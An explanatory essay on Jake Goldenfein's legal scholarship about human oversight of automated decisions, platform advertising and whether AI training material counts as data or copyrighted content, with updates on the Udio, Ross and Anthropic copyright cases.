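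Goldenfein's chapter *Lost in the Loop* appeared in July 2026 in *Global Governance by Data*, an open-access collection edited by Gavin Sullivan, Fleur Johns and Dimitri Van Den Meerssche. A month earlier, Goldenfein and Connal Parsley contributed a piece on the meaning and limits of human oversight to a Leiden University online symposium on the automated state, according to Fink and Morozova's *What It Means to Be Human in the Automated State* (2026).

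In a separate paper, *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026), Goldenfein classifies human overseers by their place in an organisation. According to the abstract, the law may require a human to serve as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". The abstract gives no examples, but the welfare officer would probably be a final decision-maker and the safety driver in a self-driving car a system operator. A supply chain input might be someone at an outside contractor who checks images for a platform.

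These people have different relationships with the organisation that controls the software, so they have different amounts of freedom and take different amounts of blame. Goldenfein argues that managers use oversight requirements to balance regulatory compliance, efficiency and liability. On this view, a rule requiring a human overseer also lets a company arrange who does the work and who is liable when it goes wrong.

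This adds a factor that both other schemes treat lightly. Two officers with the same role and the same formal power to override the software are unlikely to disagree with it equally often if one is a permanent public servant with a union and the other is a temp whose contract is about to end.

American bills give some support to his view that "human oversight" can mean different things. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes bills that forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI, bills that make a human the "final" decision-maker, and bills that require businesses to keep in-person assistance. A company could comply with one of these and still fall far short of another's requirements.

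Goldenfein's use of the evidence is less convincing. He wonders why regulators stay attached to human oversight when empirical studies "consistently" indicate that it doesn't improve performance. He also criticises the empirical literature for generalising from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". If the experiments are too artificial to show when oversight works, they are also weak evidence that it generally doesn't. His case studies of what overseers do in real organisations may answer this objection.

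### Workers and their automated managers

Goldenfein was more hopeful about human intervention in an earlier article on gig workers, who find work through apps such as Uber. Damian Clifford, Goldenfein, Aitor Jiménez and Megan Richardson argued in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) that Article 22 could give these workers a say in how software manages them. Drivers can use it without first proving that they are employees, which is a practical advantage over employment law, and a platform can't make them sign away the right to human intervention.

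The four place Article 22 in two traditions, data protection and industrial democracy. The first includes a French law of 1978 that forbade decisions based only on an automatic profile of someone's personality. They trace the second to the works councils of 1920s Germany, where employees' representatives took part in decisions about working conditions and dismissals. They conclude that Article 22 can be a collective right as well as an individual one. A union that negotiates over a system's rules could fix the problem that the lone welfare officer can't see.

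Clifford and colleagues took their main test case from drivers for Uber and its rival Ola, who sued in Amsterdam with a union's support. In March 2021 the district court ruled that Uber's system for deactivating drivers fell outside Article 22 because it was not solely automated. The drivers had more success against Ola, which had to disclose the main criteria behind its automatic penalties and deductions. Clifford and colleagues thought judges should not read "solely" too literally.

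In April 2023, two months before the article came out, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that Uber had not shown that its human review of several deactivations was much more than symbolic. The article discusses only the 2021 rulings, but the appeal decision is better evidence for its argument because the judges considered what the human reviewers did, not just whether they were involved.

The article also welcomed the EU's proposed Platform Work Directive, which extended protection to decisions that software merely supports and required platforms to consult workers about algorithmic management. But it noted that the draft gave consultation rights only to workers with an employment relationship and did little about software that constantly adjusts pay. It also cautioned that consultation might just smooth over conflict without giving workers any power.

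The EU adopted the directive in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The final version requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. This could lead humans to rubber-stamp automated decisions again, because a human can make a decision in seconds. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford labour lawyer whose team's proposals influenced the directive, has wondered whether a right to a human decision should exist (Adams-Prassl, *Should we ban automated decision-making?*, 2025).

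Goldenfein's later work on the workplace is historical. In *When algorithmic management was new*, Christopher O'Neill, Lauren Kelly, Goldenfein, Thao Phan and Jathan Sadowski (2025) study the "Engineered Standards" that Australian food and grocery companies introduced in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Under such standards, a company measures a job, calculates how long each task should take and holds workers to those times. They argue that this episode created the conditions for algorithmic management to flourish later in Australia, and connect it to a crisis in Australian industrial relations during the Accord, a wage agreement between the Labor government and the unions.

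This history also bears on human oversight in offices, because the invented officer's 135 seconds are a work standard too. Whoever set that standard affected the quality of the review as much as any rule about human oversight did.

### Australia's abandoned guardrails

The legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng points out that Australia has far fewer explicit rules on automated decisions than Britain or the EU, in a book discussed in AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025). The federal government began considering new rules in June 2023 with a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. ADM+S responded with the joint submission that appears on Goldenfein's list of works.

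The consultation led the government to propose ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI in September 2024, one of which would have required organisations to allow for human control or intervention. It published a voluntary standard at the same time. In December 2025, the government dropped the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan and relied mainly on existing laws.

A narrower change to the Privacy Act takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in software that makes, or substantially contributes to, decisions that could significantly affect people. The requirement avoids the loophole in "solely" because it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. But it does not give people a right to human review or to an explanation of their own case.

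## Who profits from data and what purposes AI serves

Human review and explanations may improve an organisation's decisions, but they don't change what the organisation wants its software to do. Goldenfein took up that problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of Social Systems* (2021), written with Sebastian Benthall, who had been a fellow with him at Cornell Tech. They asked why existing laws, and the ethical theories behind them, cope so badly with the digital economy.

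### An AI system and its owner's purpose

Their answer starts with liberalism, the political tradition behind the law of Western democracies. In their abstract in AIES's conference programme (*Paper session 3*, 2021), they describe a society of individuals who have privacy, make their own choices and deal with each other through a public market, while the state guarantees them a measure of equality. Lawmakers and researchers have approached technology in the same way. Privacy and data protection law protects people's choices, market regulation keeps trade open, and work on fairness in AI aims at equal treatment.

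Benthall and Goldenfein's argument about organisations with AI depends on *bounded rationality*, the idea that people decide as well as they can with limited time, information and ability to process it. A market can work tolerably when everyone has similar limits. But an online shop that tests thousands of prices and page designs knows far more about how its customers decide than any customer knows about the shop. In the paper's terms, the shop has exceeded its customers' bounded rationality, and companies can do the same to each other. Benthall and Goldenfein argue that private firms have consolidated markets as a result and built an unequal hierarchy of control that mainly serves shareholders.

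They conclude that an AI system is "only as ethical as the purpose of the social system that operates it". Even if engineers removed every bias from the shop's software, the shop would still use it to get more money out of people.

This is plausible as an upper limit. A good purpose isn't enough, since a well-meaning hospital can still harm patients with badly tested software. It's less clear that a selfish purpose always produces a bad system, since a company run only for its shareholders may sell software that finds tumours accurately. Benthall and Goldenfein could reply that patients benefit only as long as selling accurate software is profitable.

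As an alternative, they propose an "attention cooperative", inspired by artificial life, the study of how systems organise and maintain themselves as living things do. Members would jointly control what information reaches them and what data about them goes out. The aim would be self-government, with payment for their data much less important. Members might vote, for example, to stop ranking news by how long it holds people's attention and to give advertisers no data.

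Such a cooperative would struggle to replace a large platform. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, argues that the biggest technology firms increasingly owe their advantage to layers of data from several markets, more than to any single product or dataset. A cooperative would start with its members' data. It also couldn't count on unhappy users to switch. Goldenfein and McGuigan (2023), in *Managed Sovereigns*, call it a "false belief" that a disappointed user will simply take their data to a platform with a better deal.

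The cooperative would also be short of money. If 50,000 people each paid $4 a month, it would have $2.4 million a year, which might pay for a small team of engineers but not for a rival to YouTube. Members might still get value for their fee. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model in which users are worse off when a platform relies on advertising than when it charges a subscription. However, some users in the model naively overrate the advertisements, and people like that may not see what they would gain by leaving. An ordinary company could also sell subscriptions, so the model doesn't support cooperatives in particular.

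The cooperative would have a better chance as a filter between its members and the platforms they already use. It wouldn't need to match the platforms' data, but it would need access to their feeds, and a platform funded by advertising has good reason to refuse. Lawmakers would probably have to force the platforms to grant access. The cooperative would then depend on regulation of private markets, which Benthall and Goldenfein think has already failed.

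### The consumer and the user

*Managed Sovereigns*, which Goldenfein wrote with the media scholar Lee McGuigan, explains why the law has restricted advertising platforms so little. They argue that the business depends on two incompatible views of the same person. The "consumer" who accepts a platform's terms is a rational adult trading personal data for a service. After accepting, the same person becomes a "user", a set of habits and probabilities that the platform can predict and steer.

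Advertisers used both pictures long before the internet, telling regulators that people made up their own minds and telling clients the opposite. In 1971 a vice president of the agency J. Walter Thompson told the US Federal Trade Commission that "consumers are not sheep". Decades earlier the agency had hired John B. Watson, the psychologist who founded behaviourism, and he spent years telling its clients that science could predict and manage what people buy.

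Goldenfein and McGuigan also find three different conceptions of the person in the law. In the American system of "notice and choice", the person is a rational consumer who reads the privacy policy and decides whether the bargain is worth it. In European data protection law, the person is a "data subject" who decides how others may portray them. Goldenfein had already argued in *Monitoring Laws* that correcting a record does little to address what software infers. He and McGuigan add that users who correct their listed interests may only make themselves easier to sell to advertisers.

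Consumer protection law has the most realistic picture of consumers, because judges now accept that people have bounded rationality. In *ACCC v Google* (2021), an Australian court considered the privacy settings on Android phones. To stop Google tracking their location, users had to look past the first obvious switch and find another in a further menu. The court heard evidence from behavioural economists and decided the design would probably mislead reasonable users.

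Goldenfein and McGuigan call this a sensible development but think it helps only when people enter a platform. Judges protect the consumer from a confusing settings page, but the platform can then exploit the same mental shortcuts in the user for as long as they stay.

A behavioural economist might say that it is enough to protect people's choice at sign-up, because they can think carefully then and knowingly accept that they will be less careful later. Goldenfein and McGuigan answer that no privacy policy describes how a platform turns people into predictable propensities, and no settings page lets people choose how intensely the platform manages them. That is a good answer to consent as it works now, though a regulator could require such a setting. Goldenfein and McGuigan also doubt that people would be better off under this sort of management even if they agreed to it.

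They want regulators to recognise personalisation and targeted advertising as harms in themselves, which consumer welfare and market efficiency can't measure. They don't want lawmakers to adopt a more accurate psychology, since companies would find ways to profit from that too. Their view of targeting would be easier to accept if they said more about what the harm is. They concede that prediction and influence may work less well than advertisers claim. If targeting barely changes what people do, the case against it has to rest on the surveillance or on the platforms' power.

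### Data or content?

Online advertising relies on data about people, but generative AI also needs things that people have made. Goldenfein wrote about this material in the 2025 essay *Data or content?*. Official statisticians define data as information collected by observation, which excludes a novel or a song. In other settings, people would call such works content, and a company that wanted to use them would ask the copyright owner for a licence.

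AI companies prefer to call the material they train on "data" because licensing everything in a training dataset would be enormously complicated and expensive, and the rules on data suit them better. Regulators enforce data protection law loosely, and trade secrecy lets a company keep its dataset to itself. Goldenfein places this in a decades-old dispute. In the 1990s and 2000s, young data businesses such as Google argued for a digital "commons" against the copyright industries. After these businesses had grown into giant platforms, their critics demanded a commons of data to use against them.

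Goldenfein takes the AI companies' argument seriously. A company trains a model to capture statistical relations, such as which words and sounds tend to occur together, and has little use for any one work as something to read or hear. He concludes that training material is both content that has meaning for a human audience and data that serves as input to a machine, much like the operational images in his work on facial recognition.

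His best example is Udio, a music generator built by former Google DeepMind researchers. The major record companies sued it in June 2024 for copying their recordings to train its model. Udio replied that the companies were trying to own musical styles, which copyright doesn't protect. It described its model as "a vast store of information about what various musical styles consist of". Both sides could be right, because Udio might have copied whole songs to learn about style.

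Goldenfein thinks judges have struggled with this double character. In *Tremblay v OpenAI*, a case brought by authors, the judge treated copying as unlawful only if it led to an output substantially similar to the original book. A model that extracts only statistics might never produce such an output. In *Zhang v Google*, artists argued that an image generator had ingested their pictures whole, while Google said the generator had learned the characteristics of the things in them.

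Companies were already buying and selling the material. Goldenfein reports dozens of confirmed deals between AI companies and publishers in 2023 and 2024, worth over $350 million in all. Reddit charged about $60 million a year for access to labelled comments. The image host Photobucket said it was discussing prices of five cents to a dollar per picture, and text went for about $0.001 a word.

At that last price, a 100,000-word book earns $100, which the author may have to share with the publisher. Reddit's annual fee would buy 600,000 such books. Goldenfein writes that, for some businesses, media may now be worth more as data than as content. That could well be true of Photobucket, which was nearly defunct, but few novelists would say it of a book that earns $100 as data. Large collections bring in far more, and Goldenfein argues that publishers and record companies are becoming data intermediaries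 that sell access to theirs.

He also says it makes very little difference to these deals whether the parties call the material "content" or "data". The Reddit deal supports his claim, since Reddit was selling access to comments its users had written. Later developments in the Udio case support it less.

### What happened to the lawsuits

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license music for a new service, and Warner followed in November. Udio has since made deals with independent labels and music publishers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. The head of the American publishers' association said Udio had "accepted that it needs permission", but Udio was still arguing in court that its training was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without a licence.

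So the parties could do business without agreeing on what a recording is, as Goldenfein predicted. But the record companies got these deals by suing for copyright infringement. Without a plausible claim to the recordings, they would have given Udio much less reason to pay, so calling the material "content" mattered quite a lot.

Sony is the only major record company still suing Udio. In July 2026 the judge refused to let it add 30,442 recordings to the 333 already in the case. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so the extra recordings would have raised Udio's maximum liability from about $50 million to about $4.6 billion. Sony responded with a second lawsuit over some 30,000 tracks, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. No court has ruled on Udio's fair use defence. On 1 December a judge ordered Udio to give Sony a sample of its users'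 prompts and the resulting music by 18 December, according to the order quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

Part of Sony's case concerns how Udio obtained the songs. Udio admits that it took audio from YouTube for training, and Sony says it got around YouTube's protections against copying. In April 2026 the judge allowed this claim to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). Udio could lose on this claim even if it persuades a court that it used the songs as data and extracted only statistics.

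The other two cases are now part of larger ones. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) lists *Tremblay* among the OpenAI cases marked for transfer out of California. The New York court handling the OpenAI litigation had scheduled a decision on fair use for August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. *Zhang* is now part of a proposed class action against Google. In October 2026 the parties were still waiting to hear whether it could proceed on behalf of a class of authors and artists, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026).

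### Whether copyright law can settle it

Goldenfein considers the line between facts and expression too unstable a basis for deciding who controls training data, but American judges have begun to decide cases. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing search tool. It was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, and the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

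The Ross case is the best evidence against Goldenfein's view. The judges asked whether the summaries were original enough for copyright and whether Ross had a valid defence for copying them, and neither question required a new theory of datasets. Businesses can also work with a rule that draws imperfect lines, as long as they know when they must pay.

The ruling may not settle much for generative AI, though. Ross built a search tool that competed directly with the source of its training material, while a general chatbot has many uses that don't compete with any particular book. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the court's reasoning will carry over. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objects that the court misapplied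 merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can hardly be put any other way. The line between facts and expression, which Goldenfein distrusts, is therefore still in dispute.

Lower courts have disagreed about generative AI. In a summary of the cases, law professor Contreras (2026) contrasts two California decisions. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, the judge held that training a language model on books was fair use, but that building a general library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v Meta*, another judge thought such training would usually be unlawful, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers argued the case badly.

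Licensing deals may also affect how judges rule. In the *Ross* case, the trial court considered the harm to a potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Generative artificial intelligence*. Each new deal makes it easier for copyright owners to show that such a market exists, and to argue that unlicensed training harms it. So Goldenfein's broader point that law and markets shape each other still holds, even if copyright law turns out to be more useful than he expected.

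The paper *Beyond the AI-Copyright Wars* proposes a "dataset law" for Europe, based on the EU's AI Act, as a better way than copyright to deal with large-scale violations. Such a law would fit Goldenfein's view that a dataset is more than a collection of copyrighted works.

### Prices, creators and his next projects

It is hard to tell whether prices have risen since 2024, because most deals are private and few newer per-word prices are public. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), which documents deals from 2020 to 2025, found a fragmented market with five ways of setting prices. According to LexisNexis, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a class action. That is more than four times Goldenfein's total for confirmed deals in 2023 and 2024, but it was for past copying, so it isn't a market price for a licence.

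New intermediaries have also appeared. In January 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare bought Human Native, a marketplace where content owners could sell training data to AI companies. Kaptur's *Cloudflare's Play* describes the deal.

Much of the money may never reach the people who made the material. *The Economics of AI Training Data* found that most deals leave out the original creators. Sony has promised to share all its AI revenue with artists and songwriters. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Universal and Warner over the money from their AI settlements. A victory for content over data would therefore more certainly help record companies than musicians.

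Academics have a similar problem. Goldenfein notes that university presses have been asking authors to amend old contracts so that the presses can license their books for AI training. His University of Melbourne profile lists two related research grants, "Generative AI and the Future of Academic Writing and Publishing" under 2025 and "Monetising Data - The Growth and Governance of AI Dataset Markets" under 2027. None of the publication or grant titles on the profile is about catastrophic risk from AI or the alignment of advanced systems.
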